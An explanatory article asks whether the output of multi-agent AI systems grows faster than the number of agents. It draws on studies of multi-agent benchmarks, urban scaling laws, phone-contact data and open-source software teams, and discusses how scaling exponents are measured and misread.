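# Does the output of multi-agent AI systems grow faster than the number of agents?

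## What superlinear scaling means and how it is measured

Superlinear scaling means that a group's total output grows faster than its number of members. Cities are the best-known example, since large ones tend to produce more patents and have higher wages per inhabitant than small ones. The concept also applies to AI, where developers now run many copies of a language model side by side on one task. If ten copies working together produce more than ten times what one copy produces, returns are superlinear. If they produce exactly ten times as much, returns are linear, and if they produce less than that, returns are sublinear.

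The answer determines how much extra computing power is worth. A trained model costs little to copy, so a laboratory with more chips can run more copies. If returns are superlinear, doubling the number of copies more than doubles the work they do, and the laboratory with the largest group gains an advantage out of proportion to its spending. The answer also affects safety testing. *Superminds Test* (Li, Li et al., 2026) observes that standard benchmarks measure what a single agent can do in isolation. If each copy becomes more productive in a larger group, a test of one copy gives little idea of what a thousand can do together.

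### Agents, topologies and token budgets

An agent is a language model running in a loop. It takes an action, such as a web search or a computer command, receives the result, and chooses the next action, for as many steps as the task needs. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) divides an agent into four parts: the model that does the reasoning, the tools it can call, a memory, and a rule for choosing the next action based on past actions and results. By its definition, a model that rereads and corrects its own work is still one agent, because it does all of this in one loop. A multi-agent system has several agents working on the same task or in the same environment, whether or not they exchange messages.

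A system's topology is the pattern of which agents can communicate with each other. Kim and colleagues compare four topologies. In an independent system, the agents never communicate, and a final step collects their results. A centralised system is a star, in which one orchestrator communicates with every worker. In a decentralised system, every agent can communicate with every other, and a hybrid system adds some links between workers to the star. Topology greatly affects traffic. Ten workers around an orchestrator need ten links, while ten agents that all communicate with each other need 45, and a hundred such agents need 4,950.

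Communication between agents costs money. Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The token budget is the total number of tokens the agents may read and write, and it is a rough measure of computing cost.

The system in *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) illustrates most of these terms. It is a model trained to work as a small company, in which a "CEO" agent hires up to eight specialists who share files and a message board. Every agent runs on the same model weights. The specialists differ only in their instructions and in what they have read so far.

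### The power law

Researchers usually describe growth with group size by a power law, which relates total output Y to the number of members N:

Y = Y0 × N^β

In the scaling law Y = Y0 N^β, Y0 is the output of a group of one, and the exponent β sets how fast output Y grows with group size N. Output per member is proportional to N^(β−1), so it rises with group size when β is above 1, stays constant when β equals 1, and falls when β is below 1.

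Suppose β is 1.15, a typical value for the economic output of cities. Van Raan (2021) calculates in *German Cities with Universities* that doubling the population then multiplies output by 2^1.15, or 2.22. A tenfold increase in population multiplies output by 14.1, so output per person rises by 41%.

| β | Output after doubling N | Output after a tenfold increase in N | Output per member after a tenfold increase |
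|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | × 1.80 | × 7.1 | 29% lower |
| 1 | × 2 | × 10 | unchanged |
| 1.15 | × 2.22 | × 14.1 | 41% higher |

The difference in output between β = 1 and β = 1.15 grows with the number of members. When membership increases a thousandfold, output at β = 1.15 increases about 2,800-fold, so each member produces about 2.8 times as much as before.

Two observations are enough to calculate an exponent:

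β = ln(Y2/Y1) / ln(N2/N1)

If five agents finish 100 tasks in a day and ten agents finish 222, the exponent is ln 2.22 divided by ln 2, which is 1.15.

That number applies at other group sizes only if output follows a power law, which assumes that every doubling brings the same proportional gain in output per member, here 11%, whether the group grows from two to four or from 5,000 to 10,000. *The hypothesis of urban scaling* (2013) derives the law for cities from this assumption and treats it as a property of cities on average, from which any single city can deviate. The assumption may not hold for agents. *Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) compares four increasingly complex designs, from one agent to seven, and finds that accuracy peaks at an intermediate level of complexity. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, 2026) finds that the best number of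 agents depends on the type of task. If a curve rises and then falls, its exponent varies with the number of agents, so no single value describes the whole curve.

### Better than one agent, better than separate agents, better per agent

A finding that agents "do better together" can mean several things, and the differences matter a good deal.

Superlinear scaling may mean only that the group beats one agent. Li, Li and colleagues define collective intelligence roughly as a group result that exceeds what the best member achieves alone. But extra attempts can produce such a result without any cooperation. A fairer comparison is with an independent baseline, in which the same number of agents work with the same token budget but don't communicate. Li and colleagues point out that agents that never read each other's output amount to separate agents, however capable each one is. The difference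 between the group's result and this baseline shows how much communication adds.

Superlinear scaling means that output per agent rises as the group grows. Testing for it requires measuring output at several group sizes.

The Avalon-M1 results show how much the measured gain depends on the baseline. On a benchmark of olympiad-level mathematical proofs, a single agent scored 23.8% and the organisation with eight hires scored 39.0%, a gain of 15 points. Eight agents working separately, with the same model then picking the best answer, scored 34.8%. A single agent that had to keep working until it had written as many tokens as the whole organisation scored 38.8%, so most of the gain over one agent came from extra computation. Averaged over 14 benchmarks, the organisation's lead over the separate agents was less than a point. These figures don't measure whether a larger organisation produces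 more per agent.

Some invented numbers make the logic plainer. Let one agent produce 10 units of work a day.

- Ten agents on a joint project produce 40 units, and ten separate agents whose best result counts produce 15. The group beats both comparisons, yet output per agent has fallen from 10 to 4, and the exponent is 0.60.
- On jobs that simply add up, ten separate agents produce 100 units and twenty produce 200. Communicating groups of the same sizes produce 120 and 240. Communication is worth 20% at both sizes, but between ten and twenty agents the exponent is exactly 1. The benefit is real and does not grow.
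- Two communicating agents get in each other's way and produce 5 units, while ten produce 60. Output per agent rises from 2.5 to 6, which is strongly superlinear over that range, and the group of ten still falls well short of the 100 units that ten separate agents would produce.

An exponent above 1 can describe a group whose output started low and is only recovering, so the exponent should be reported with the baseline.

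The strength of the baseline depends on how the separate results are combined. Kim and colleagues joined the outputs of their independent agents end to end, without voting on or comparing them, to isolate the effect of parallel work. Those systems succeeded on 37.0% of tasks on average, against 46.6% for a single agent. Zarov and colleagues used a selector that read all eight attempts, and it performed nearly as well as the full organisation. A communicating group therefore looks much better compared with the first baseline than with the second.

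### What to count as output

Percentage scores are the most common measure of AI performance, but they are nearly useless for measuring superlinear scaling because they cannot exceed 100%. If one agent scores 50%, a group can at most double that score, which for eight agents gives an exponent of ln 2 / ln 8, or 0.33. Starting from the 23.8% on the proof benchmark, eight agents could reach at most 0.69. In both cases the ceiling guarantees a sublinear result. It also helps explain why Kim and colleagues find that extra agents stop helping once a single agent solves more than about 45% of the tasks. A ceiling can only shrink a gain, however, and they attribute the outright losses to coordination overhead that exceeds the small improvement still possible.

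Measures without a ceiling include money earned, problems solved from a large supply, and the time needed to reach a fixed standard. A system can improve on one measure without improving on another. Avalon-M1's organisation of nine agents scored about the same as the single agent with matched tokens but finished in roughly a third of the time. (The times are reconstructed from logs at fixed reading and writing speeds, which removes the effect of busy servers.) As a rate of work, a threefold speed-up from nine agents corresponds to an exponent of 0.5, and superlinear scaling requires an exponent above 1. Zarov and colleagues measure quantity in lines of code, which grew sublinearly. They call this a proxy for output, not verified productivity.

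The right measure depends on the purpose. Someone forecasting the pace of research would want to know how quickly work of a given quality appears. A safety evaluator may care more about whether a group can do something that no single agent can, which an exponent fitted to a smooth trend could miss.

More agents usually use more tokens, and not always in proportion. Kim and colleagues gave single agents and groups the same maximum total number of reasoning steps, but still recorded overheads of 58% for independent systems, 263% for decentralised, 285% for centralised and 515% for hybrid ones. In *Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, by contrast, cost grew roughly in line with the number of agents. Suppose output grows as N^1.15 while tokens grow as N^1.3, because each agent has to read output from more agents. Output then grows only as the 0.88th power of tokens (1.15 divided by 1.3),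 so a laboratory that pays by the token would see diminishing returns even though output is superlinear in the number of agents.

Even N can be ambiguous. Zarov and colleagues count the specialists and leave out the CEO. They note that if output were proportional to everyone in the organisation, a fit against one to eight specialists would give an exponent of about 0.73. In *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) object to head counts more generally, because they mix up the resources a group uses with how much independent evidence it supplies. Their own scaling law also contains a β, but it describes how fast agreement between agents falls as the team grows. They restrict it to values between 0 and 1, so their fit could not show superlinear scaling even if it existed.

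### Fitting an exponent to data

With more than two observations, researchers usually estimate the exponent by regression on logarithms. Taking the logarithm of both sides turns the power law into a straight line, ln Y = ln Y0 + β ln N, with slope β. *Is this scaling nonlinear?* (Leitão, Miotto and colleagues, 2016) describes the standard procedure, in which researchers fit the line by least squares, take an R² near 1 as a sign of a good fit, and conclude that scaling is nonlinear if the 95% confidence interval for β excludes 1.

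They criticize each step. R² measures how much of the variation the line accounts for, but a high value does not show that the data plausibly came from such a law. The confidence interval is valid only if the scatter around the line has the assumed form, and in their city data it usually did not. Since zero has no logarithm, the method also discards every city without a patent. In agent experiments, the same step would discard every run that produced nothing, even though failed runs often distinguish one group size from another.

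Their alternative is to fit each model twice, once with β free and once with β fixed at 1, and check whether the free version fits enough better to justify its extra parameter, since it will always fit at least as well. Leitão and colleagues applied five such models to 15 datasets, and the conclusion often depended on what the model assumed about scatter. For cinema attendance in European cities, the ordinary regression gave an exponent of 1.46, but a model with more flexible scatter gave 1.00.

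Pooling unlike cases can also distort the exponent. Van Raan obtains an exponent of 1.34 for cities in western Germany but only 1.03 for the whole country, whose regions differ widely in wealth. A fit that combines coding and trading tasks risks the same distortion, so it is better to estimate the exponent separately for each kind of task. The exponent can also differ depending on whether it is measured across many groups at one time or by following one group as it grows. *Cross-sectional Urban Scaling Fails in Predicting Temporal Growth of Cities* (2019) gives these two exponents separate names and, as its title states, finds that the first does not predict growth over time. Experimenters with agents have an advantage because they can set the size of the group and hold the task fixed. They lose some of this control when a lead agent decides how many others to hire within a limit, as in Avalon-M1.

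A narrow range of sizes is the hardest problem to overcome. Barthelemy (2019), in *Tomography of scaling*, shows that a proportional error η in the larger group's output shifts the two-point exponent by ln(1 + η) / ln(N2/N1), where N1 and N2 are the sizes of the smaller and larger groups. If a system is perfectly linear but luck raises the larger group's output by 10%, the measured exponent is 1.14 when that group is twice the size of the smaller one, which could pass for a typical city's exponent, and 1.02 when it is a hundred times the size. Barthelemy regards a hundredfold range as roughly the minimum for establishing a power law.

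Agent experiments fall well short of that minimum. Kim and colleagues test up to four agents. Zarov and colleagues fit an exponent to data from one to eight specialists, and they acknowledge that such an analysis would normally need a range of orders of magnitude. They also mention that OpenAI ran around 10,000 agents at once in the group that produced its final proof for the Navier-Stokes problem. When extrapolating from eight agents to 10,000, an error of 0.1 in the exponent changes the predicted output by about a factor of two. City data do reach the minimum, since most of the datasets that Leitão and colleagues examined span about two orders of magnitude, for instance from 100,000 inhabitants to 10 million.

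## What data from cities and human teams show

The standard exponents for cities come from Bettencourt, Lobo and colleagues (2007), in *Growth, innovation, scaling, and the pace of life in cities*. They gathered data on national systems of cities, mostly in the United States but also in China and Europe, covering quantities as different as patents and the length of electrical cables. A city's legal boundary often divides its economy, so they used areas that approximate a single labour market. In the United States this is the metropolitan statistical area, a core city plus the surrounding counties from which many people commute to it. They then estimated the exponents by the standard regression, with a correction for uneven scatter.

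The exponents fall into three groups. Jobs, homes and other things that each person needs grow in step with population. Infrastructure grows more slowly because people share it. Wages, patents and other products of social life, including crime and some infectious diseases, grow faster than population.

| Quantity | Place and year | β | Change per person when population doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
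| New patents | US, 2001 | 1.27 | +21% |
| Inventors | US, 2001 | 1.25 | +19% |
| Total wages | US, 2002 | 1.12 | +9% |
| GDP | China, 2002 | 1.15 | +11% |
| GDP | EU, 1999–2003 | 1.26 | +20% |
| GDP | Germany, 2003 | 1.13 | +9% |
| Serious crimes | US, 2003 | 1.16 | +12% |
| Total employment | US, 2001 | 1.01 | +1% |
| Road surface | Germany, 2002 | 0.83 | −11% |
| Petrol stations | US, 2001 | 0.77 | −15% |

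The table has no figure for the gross domestic product (GDP) of American cities, but Barthelemy obtained an exponent of 1.11 for 2013. In his fits, population accounts for 98% of the variation in total GDP between American cities (on a logarithmic scale) but only 42% of the variation in GDP per person, so much of the apparent regularity comes from using totals. A large city produces more than a small one mainly because it has more people. The superlinear effect is a modest rise in GDP per person with population, and individual cities scatter widely around that trend.

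Bettencourt and colleagues attribute the superlinear group to social interaction because quantities as different as wages, patents and walking speed all increase with city size in a similar way. They infer the role of social interaction from the pattern of exponents, and their data do not directly measure how many people each resident deals with.

### Telephone contacts

If contact between people produces the extra output, the number of contacts should also grow faster than population. *The scaling of human interactions with city size* (Schläpfer, Bettencourt and colleagues, 2012) tested this with 440 million mobile phone records collected over 15 months in Portugal. The researchers counted two people as contacts only if each had called the other, which removes most call centres and wrong numbers. The phone operator served only about 20% of the population, so they scaled up each city's total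 contacts to match its number of residents.

Total contacts grew as population to the power of 1.12, so the average person has about 9% more contacts each time the population doubles. (The paper reports 12%, but 2^0.12 is 1.09.) A resident of Lisbon, with half a million people, had about twice as many contacts as a resident of Lixa, a town of 4,000. In Britain, where the data covered nearly all landlines for a month, the exponents for 24 cities ranged from 1.08 to 1.14.

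In the Portuguese data, the whole distribution of contacts shifts upwards in larger cities, so the rise comes from most callers having more contacts and not from a few very sociable people. Yet the chance that two of a person's contacts also call each other stays at about 25% in cities of every size. People in Lisbon seem to live in groups as tightly knit as those in small towns, but also to know more people. When Schläpfer and colleagues simulated the spread of information through this network, it travelled faster in larger cities, with a scaling exponent for speed of 0.11 to 0.15.

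Data from Brazil show a similar result under very different economic conditions. *Validating Urban Scaling Laws through Mobile Phone Data* (Alencar, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) analysed 3.1 billion call records from 2013 and studied the country's 100 largest cities. It reports an exponent of 1.19 for contacts and 1.25 for trips of more than two kilometres. Both figures are corrected for the number of phone numbers on the operator's network, which grew with an exponent of 1.29. Contacts per user rose as the 0.15th power of the number of users, and 1 + 1.29 × 0.15 gives 1.19. Without the correction, the exponent for contacts would have been about 1.49. The exponent for GDP is 1.12 with a standard error of 0.08, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.96 to 1.28, so the Brazilian GDP data alone can't rule out linear growth.

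Alencar and colleagues do not settle the direction of causation. Talking and traveling more may make people richer, but richer people can also afford more calls and trips.

### England and Wales

The finding did not hold in its most thorough test outside the United States. In *Constructing cities, deconstructing scaling laws*, Arcaute, Hatna and colleagues (2013) defined their own city boundaries by grouping census wards from the 8,850 in England and Wales. They joined neighbouring wards whose population density exceeded a threshold, then added any ward that sent more than a given share of its commuters to the resulting cluster. They varied the density threshold from 1 to 40 people per hectare, along with the commuting share and the minimum population, to produce more than 20,000 sets of city boundaries.

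At a density threshold of 14 people per hectare, the clusters closely match the built-up areas visible in satellite images. Total income across these 535 cities has an exponent of 1.00 (95% interval 0.99 to 1.02), or 1.01 with commuter belts included. Income stays close to linear across the whole range of density and commuting thresholds, so changing the boundaries does not make it fit the theory. Infrastructure doesn't fit either, since road area also has an exponent of 1.00. Employment in finance, at 1.08, is one of the few clear exceptions.

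The results for patents depend more on which cities are included. Patents grow superlinearly across all cities above 10,000 people, but with a minimum of 50,000 the exponent is 0.98, with an interval of 0.84 to 1.13. This is partly because patents are rare and clustered. Some cities of more than 180,000 people had no patent in over a decade, while some places with fewer than 2,000 people had several. The most productive places for their size were towns such as Cambridge and Guildford, which have universities or the headquarters of technology companies.

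To test whether building cities from small areas such as wards hides superlinear growth, *Superlinear scaling in the urban system of England of Wales* (Hatna, 2017) applied the same procedure to the United States and to England and Wales. Income scaled superlinearly with population in American cities, with an exponent of 1.04, and linearly in England and Wales, so the difference between the countries is real. The size of the American effect still depends on how city boundaries are drawn. With the official statistical areas the exponent is 1.08, so a doubling of population adds 5.7% to income per person, compared with 2.8% at an exponent of 1.04. At high density thresholds, American cities break up into small cores and the superlinear relation disappears.

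Hatna gives location as one reason for the contrast. Neighbouring cities have more similar average incomes in England and Wales than in the United States, and small cities near London are richer than expected for their size. These small cities may in effect be part of a much larger economy. Arcaute and colleagues similarly argue that London's influence makes it hard to divide the country into separate cities.

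The British telephone data make this result harder for the contact theory to explain. Contacts in British cities grow faster than population, with an exponent of at least 1.08, yet income in England and Wales grows only in proportion to population. The comparison is loose because the two datasets cover different sets of cities and are four years apart. But it suggests that a group can have more contact per member without earning more per member.

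### Whether one power law describes the data

Barthelemy calculates an exponent for every pair of cities, rather than fitting one line through all of them, and plots it against the ratio of the two populations. If a single power law holds, the exponents should converge on one value for pairs with very different populations. He then picks as a benchmark the city whose exponents with all the others vary least, and takes their average as an "effective" exponent. Finally, he uses this exponent to predict the figure for every other city and counts how many predictions are within a factor of two of the actual figure.

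For GDP in American cities the method confirms the usual result. The effective exponent is 1.13, close to the fitted 1.11, and 98% of the predictions come within a factor of two. Patents give a different answer in each region:

| Patents in | Fitted β | Effective β | Predictions within a factor of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK cities | 1.06 | 0.96 | 62% |
| US cities | 1.35 | 1.19 | 55% |
| Cities in OECD countries | 1.28 | 1.43 | 37% |

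Barthelemy suspects that no single exponent works for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, because the data pool very different economies. Leitão and colleagues had classified the same data as linear. The exponent of 1.35 fitted to American data for 2005 is also well above the 1.27 that Bettencourt and colleagues obtained for 2001.

Even where output per person clearly rises with size, the curve may not be a power law. A straight line with a threshold fits the American patent data equally well. On that line, a city below about 10,500 people produces no patents, and above that size each additional resident adds the same number. The local exponent is P / (P − Pc), where P is the population and Pc is the threshold. That is 1.27 for a city of 50,000 but only 1.01 for a city of a million. Barthelemy's comparison of pairs still favours a superlinear law, but the two can't be told apart by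 fit alone.

Another possibility is logarithmic growth. *Income Inequalities Increase with City Size* (2023), a study of French data, finds that mean income rises with the logarithm of population. Total income then grows roughly as N × log N, and *Superlinear Scaling for Innovation in Cities* (Arbesman, Kleinberg and Strogatz, 2008) shows that such a curve can be mistaken for a power law with an exponent of 1.05. Its true local exponent is 1 + 1/ln N, which falls from 1.09 at 100,000 people to 1.06 at 10 million. The choice of curve hardly matters within the range of the data, but it matters a great deal for extrapolation, because under either of these alternatives each doubling brings a smaller proportional gain per member than the last.

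### More inventors, better workers or a few very high earners

If output per person does rise with city size, the simplest explanation is that people become more productive around more people. But the evidence also supports three explanations that depend on who lives in large cities.

**Inventors.** In *Invention in the city*, Bettencourt, Lobo and Strumsky (2007) matched 2.9 million US patents granted between 1980 and 2001 to about two million inventors in 331 metropolitan areas. Larger areas produced more patents per resident, but they also had more inventors per resident by nearly the same margin, so patents per inventor stayed essentially constant. Patents per resident equal inventors per resident times patents per inventor, so the excess exponent of 0.27 for 2001 (see the first table) splits into 0.25 for inventors per resident and 0.02 for patents per inventor. In a city ten times larger,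 the average inventor would have about 5% more patents, a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

*Invention in the city* also tests whether the network of co-inventors explains the pattern. The network's structure correlates only weakly with patenting and does not account for the increase, which is evidence against the idea that inventors in large cities do better because their collaborators are better connected. Contact could still matter in another way, because the study counts people as inventors only if they have been granted a patent. An engineer who patents only because they live in a large city would therefore appear in the data as an additional inventor, with no change in productivity.

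**Migration of skilled people.** Large cities may also attract people who would have been productive anywhere. Arbesman and colleagues, whose model derives superlinear output from social ties, acknowledge that a better-educated population would be enough to raise output per person. In the United States, Hatna finds an exponent of 1.05 for the number of adults whose highest qualification is a master's degree and 0.95 for those who stopped at high school. He then estimates what each city would earn if all its workers received the national average pay for their occupation or industry. These estimates have an exponent of 1.01 to 1.02, compared with 1.04 for actual income, so the mix of jobs accounts for a quarter to a half of the excess over 1.

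The rest arises because similar jobs pay more in larger cities. Contact with other people may make those workers more productive, or the most able people in each occupation may move to the largest cities. Broad census categories cannot separate these two effects. Some of the higher pay may also compensate for the cost of living. Bettencourt and colleagues note that housing costs also grow superlinearly, at about the same rate as average wealth.

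A few very high earners can make a city's total income grow faster than its population even if nearly everyone's income stays the same. Suppose that one resident in a thousand earns a million a year in a city of 100,000, that one in a hundred does in a city of a million, and that everyone else in both cities earns 30,000. Total income then grows with population with an exponent of 1.11, about the same as American wages, although 99% of residents in the larger city earn no more than nearly everyone in the smaller one.

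Income data show some of this pattern. *The scaling of income inequality in cities* (Sarkar, Phibbs and Simpson, 2015) reports exponents of 0.94 to 1.00 for the lowest income groups in Australian cities and 1.00 to 1.21 for the highest. Total income is only slightly superlinear, with exponents of 1.03 to 1.05. In France, the spread of incomes also widens with city size. The most direct evidence comes from *Urban scaling laws arise from within-city inequalities* (Keuschnigg, 2024), which uses data on individuals in Europe and the United States. It finds that the most connected, productive and inventive residents, and the growth of their lead over other residents with city size, account for 36% to 80% of the scaling effects reported in earlier studies. In Leipzig University's *Benefits of big city life only for the elite* (2023), Keuschnigg warns that urban growth may be less stable than it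 looks, because these elites move readily to wherever the money is.

This partly conflicts with the Portuguese phone data, in which most callers gained contacts. Both findings can be true if contacts spread widely but the resulting income goes to a few people.

These explanations matter for AI because copies of one model start with the same abilities. A larger group of copies does not attract more talented members, so any part of a city's exponent that comes from migration has no equivalent among them. Developers can give agents different tools and instructions, but they can do that at any group size. Superlinear returns among agents would have to come from something that changes with group size, such as communication, specialisation or a better chance of an exceptional result. An urban exponent of 1.15 is therefore a poor forecast for agents, even before accounting for how differently they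 work from people.

### Comparing cities at one date and following one city

Nearly all of these exponents come from comparing different cities in the same year. They can predict what a small city will gain if it grows only if size is the main thing that distinguishes large cities from small ones. Bettencourt encouraged using them as predictions when he told Scientific American, for *If You Can Make it There*, that the laws suggest how "your city will behave as it grows".

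Suppose a city of 100,000 produces 30,000 per resident, and a port city of a million produces 42,000 per resident because of its harbour. Comparing the two gives an exponent of 1.15. But if each city's output per resident stays the same as it grows, the exponent over time is exactly 1 in both, and adding 900,000 people to the smaller city would not raise its output per resident to 42,000. High productivity can also make a city large, because high wages attract newcomers, and a comparison at one date would then make size look like the cause of the productivity.

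Following one city over time has a different problem, because national growth raises the city's income whether or not its size matters. If a city's population rises by 10% while income per person rises by 30% nationwide, the city's total income rises by 43%. The formula for two observations then gives an exponent of 3.75, even though the larger population did nothing to raise income per person. A researcher has to remove the national trend first, and the estimated exponent depends on how accurately this is done.

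The boldest claim in the 2007 paper is that cities need major innovations at ever shorter intervals to avoid collapse. Bettencourt and colleagues assume that a city spends its output on maintaining its residents and adding new ones, and they put the superlinear exponent into the resulting growth equation. If β is above 1 and initial output is high enough, population in the equation grows faster than exponentially and becomes infinite at a finite date, typically a few decades away for a large city. Since resources are limited, they conclude that this growth would end in collapse without the innovations. The argument applies an exponent measured between cities to a single city over time, a step that *Cross-sectional Urban Scaling Fails in Predicting Temporal Growth of Cities* found to be unreliable.

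*Cities and Ideas*, an analysis of nearly every US patent granted between 1836 and 2010, finds that large cities gave inventors a considerable advantage for most of the twentieth century, but that this advantage has eroded in recent decades. Barthelemy adds that a dataset may mix cities at different stages of development. Comparisons between cities do not provide the exponent for a growing group, which a laboratory needs when deciding whether to double its number of agents.

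### Open-source software teams

Open-source software is a closer parallel to a group of agents, because the members work on one product and the record of every change is public. The evidence conflicts here too. Sornette, Maillart and Ghezzi (2014), in *How Much Is the Whole Really More than the Sum of Its Parts?*, compared the output of projects with their number of active developers. They found a median exponent of about 4/3 for groups of five to a few hundred people, which means that doubling the group multiplies output by about 2.5. The exponent varied between projects, from slightly below 1 up to 3.

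Scholtes, Mavrodiev and Schweitzer (2016) reached the opposite conclusion in *From Aristotle to Ringelmann*. They examined 58 projects with more than 30,000 developers and 580,000 commits (saved sets of code changes), and found that output per member fell as teams grew. The title refers to Maximilien Ringelmann, a French engineer who observed that each person pulls less hard on a rope in a group than alone.

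The studies use different projects and measure output and team size differently. Sornette and colleagues count commits, whereas Scholtes and colleagues measure how much of the code's text changed. A commit can correct one letter or add a thousand lines, so a team that saves its work in smaller pieces appears more productive when output is measured in commits, but not when it is measured by the amount of text changed.

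The definition of a member probably matters more. Sornette and colleagues count the developers who contribute within a window of a few days, while Scholtes and colleagues count everyone who has contributed over many months. Suppose that ten regular developers each make ten commits a week, and that 90 other people each make one commit a year. A one-week window contains about 12 active developers, who average more than eight commits each. A one-year window contains 100 members, who average about one commit a week. As a project becomes popular, it attracts more occasional contributors, so its output per member falls by the long count even if the regular developers work as before.

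The short window can distort the result in the other direction. If five people make two commits each in a quiet week, and ten people make four each in the week before a release, output quadruples while the number of active developers doubles, which gives an exponent of 2. The deadline may have caused both increases, without any developer making another more productive. Sornette and colleagues propose two kinds of mechanism, one in which developers stimulate each other's work and one in which rare bursts of very high output dominate the total. The second resembles the role of very high earners in cities and does not require cooperation.

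Scholtes and colleagues offer evidence that the need to coordinate lowers productivity. They treat developers as linked if they edit the same code, and find that the fall in productivity is related to how quickly these links multiply as the team grows. A project whose members can work on separate files should therefore lose less productivity as it grows. But volunteers choose which projects to join and when to contribute, so neither study shows how the same project would have done with a different number of developers.

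## How contacts between members can raise output per member

If people produce more because they deal with one another, total output depends on the number of members N, the average number of useful contacts each member has, k, and the output of each contact, g. Multiplying them gives the contact model:

Y = g × N × k

*Mathematical models to explain the origin of urban scaling laws* (Ribeiro and Rybski, 2021) reviews the main theories of urban scaling, most of which have this formula at their core. The theories differ mainly in how they calculate k. If g is constant and every member has 20 contacts whatever the size of the group, output is proportional to N and β equals 1. Output per member rises only if k or g rises with N. If g is constant and k grows as N^δ, β is 1 + δ, so an exponent of 1.15 requires each member to have about 11% more contacts whenever the group doubles in size.

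### Possible pairs and actual contacts

A group of N members contains N(N−1)/2 possible pairs, so doubling N roughly quadruples the number of pairs. If every pair produced something, β would be close to 2. Engineers use the name Metcalfe's law for the idea that a network's value grows with the square of its number of users. *Modeling cities* (2019) suggests that superlinear urban exponents may come from this quadratic growth.

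But the number of pairs is only an upper limit on the number of contacts. *On the scaling of functional spaces, from smart cities to cloud computing* (Burgess 2016) derives the law only by assuming that every link has positive value and that links are dense enough to involve everyone. People have far fewer contacts than this limit allows. To meet everyone in a city of a million once a year, a resident would have to meet nearly two people a minute, day and night. Lisbon has about 125 times as many people as Lixa, yet in the Portuguese phone data its residents had only about twice as many contacts each. A theory of urban scaling therefore has to explain why the number of contacts per person grows with population and why it grows so slowly.

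### Deriving an exponent of 7/6

Bettencourt (2013), in *The Origins of Scaling in Cities*, calculates k from how closely people are packed together. Imagine that each resident travels a path of fixed length and meets everyone within a few metres of it. The path covers a fixed area, so the number of people met is proportional to the density of people in the streets and other shared spaces. If these spaces have a total area S, then k is proportional to N/S and output to N²/S. Were S to grow in step with N, density would stay the same and output would be linear. The derivation shows why S should grow more slowly:

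1. Residents must be able to afford to reach any part of the city, or it is really several towns side by side. The cost of crossing it is proportional to its diameter, which is the square root of its land area A. Bettencourt requires even a newcomer, whose income is proportional to N/A, to cover this cost. Setting N/A proportional to A^(1/2) gives A ∝ N^(2/3).
2. The average distance between neighbours is (A/N)^(1/2), and each new resident adds a stretch of street of about that length. The total is N × (A/N)^(1/2), or A^(1/2) × N^(1/2). Substituting the result for A gives S ∝ N^(1/3 + 1/2) = N^(5/6).
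3. Output is proportional to N²/S, which is N²/N^(5/6) = N^(7/6).

The predicted exponent is therefore 7/6, or about 1.17. When the population doubles, street area grows by 78%, and each resident has 12% more contacts and produces 12% more. Using land area instead of street area in the last step would give an exponent of 4/3. Bettencourt considers this too high because people meet in the spaces that streets and other networks provide.

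The derivation also assumes that human effort has a limit. Residents of large cities meet more people because the same walk takes them past more people. They don't travel further or get more out of each contact.

American data support the infrastructure exponent better than the output exponent. Bettencourt's fit for road area is 0.85 (95% interval 0.81 to 0.89), which is consistent with 5/6. His fit for metropolitan economic output is 1.13 (1.10 to 1.15), and the whole interval is slightly below 7/6. The exponent for patents, 1.27, is well above 7/6. Burgess suggests that patents benefit from city size twice, because laboratories depend on specialists such as patent lawyers, whose services also benefit from city size. That adds 1/6 a second time and gives 4/3. Another explanation is that some projects need more partners than others. Ribeiro and Rybski describe a model by Yang and colleagues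 in which the chance of finding q partners grows as k^q, so β is 1 + qδ. With the Portuguese figure of 0.12 for δ, the exponent would be 1.12 for projects that need one partner and 1.24 for those that need two, close to the figures for wages and patents. The match is suggestive, but the phone data do not show how many partners a patent needs.

### Rising transport costs

Larger cities produce more per resident than smaller ones, but they also lose more energy per resident in transport. Bettencourt treats the movement of people and goods like an electric current, in which the energy lost is the square of the flow times the resistance. The total flow grows in proportion to the population N, while resistance falls as N^(−5/6) because larger cities have more and wider routes. The loss therefore grows as N²/N^(5/6), or N^(7/6). Output also grows as N^(7/6), so the ratio of output to loss stays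 the same as a city grows.

At a given population, a city can also have too much mixing. Bettencourt combines the output of a contact and the area a resident covers into one quantity, G. Output grows as G^(1/3) and transport losses grow as G^(2/3), so doubling G raises output by 26% and losses by 59%. Net output is highest when G is about an eighth of the value at which losses use up all the output. Above that value, he expects a city may split into separate regions.

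A city can also have too little mixing. In this theory, if residents can reach only scattered parts of the city, it works like a set of separate communities. In the extreme case, δ falls to zero and the superlinear gain vanishes, however large the population.

Barthelemy (2019) objects in *The Statistical Physics of Cities* that the theory is hard to connect to specific mechanisms at the level of individuals. *Urban Scaling Laws* (2024) questions whether a city's internal properties can explain its output when cities constantly exchange goods, services and people. The exponent is little help in judging the theory, since models with quite different premises produce nearly the same number.

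### Ties between distant groups

The model by Arbesman and colleagues replaces physical distance with social distance. They place a city's residents at the ends of a branching tree, in which people form households, households form blocks, and blocks form neighbourhoods. The distance d between two people is the number of levels up the tree to the smallest group that contains both, so members of one household are at distance 1.

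If each group contains b smaller groups, a person has roughly b^d others at distance d. The chance of knowing any one of them falls as b^(−φd), where φ measures how quickly ties thin out with distance. The value of a tie changes as b^(λd), where λ is positive if contacts between unlike people produce more. Multiplying the three terms gives the output from ties at distance d, and adding up all distances gives:

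β = 2 − φ + λ, provided that φ is less than 1 + λ

If φ is larger than that, distant ties are too rare to matter and growth is linear. A larger city then has more neighbourhoods of the same kind, with no added benefit from being together.

Superlinear growth can arise in two ways. When φ is below 1, distant ties are common enough that k grows with the city. When φ is above 1, k levels off, but output per person can still rise if distant ties contribute more than close ones. Arbesman and colleagues simulate this second case with φ at 1.1 and λ at 0.3, and obtain an exponent of about 1.2. They illustrate the value of distant ties with the sociologist Mark Granovetter's account of two Boston neighbourhoods that faced redevelopment. Residents of the West End had strong ties within their own circles but few between them, and failed to organise against the demolition of much of the area. Residents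 of Charlestown, where Granovetter saw richer links between groups, organised successfully.

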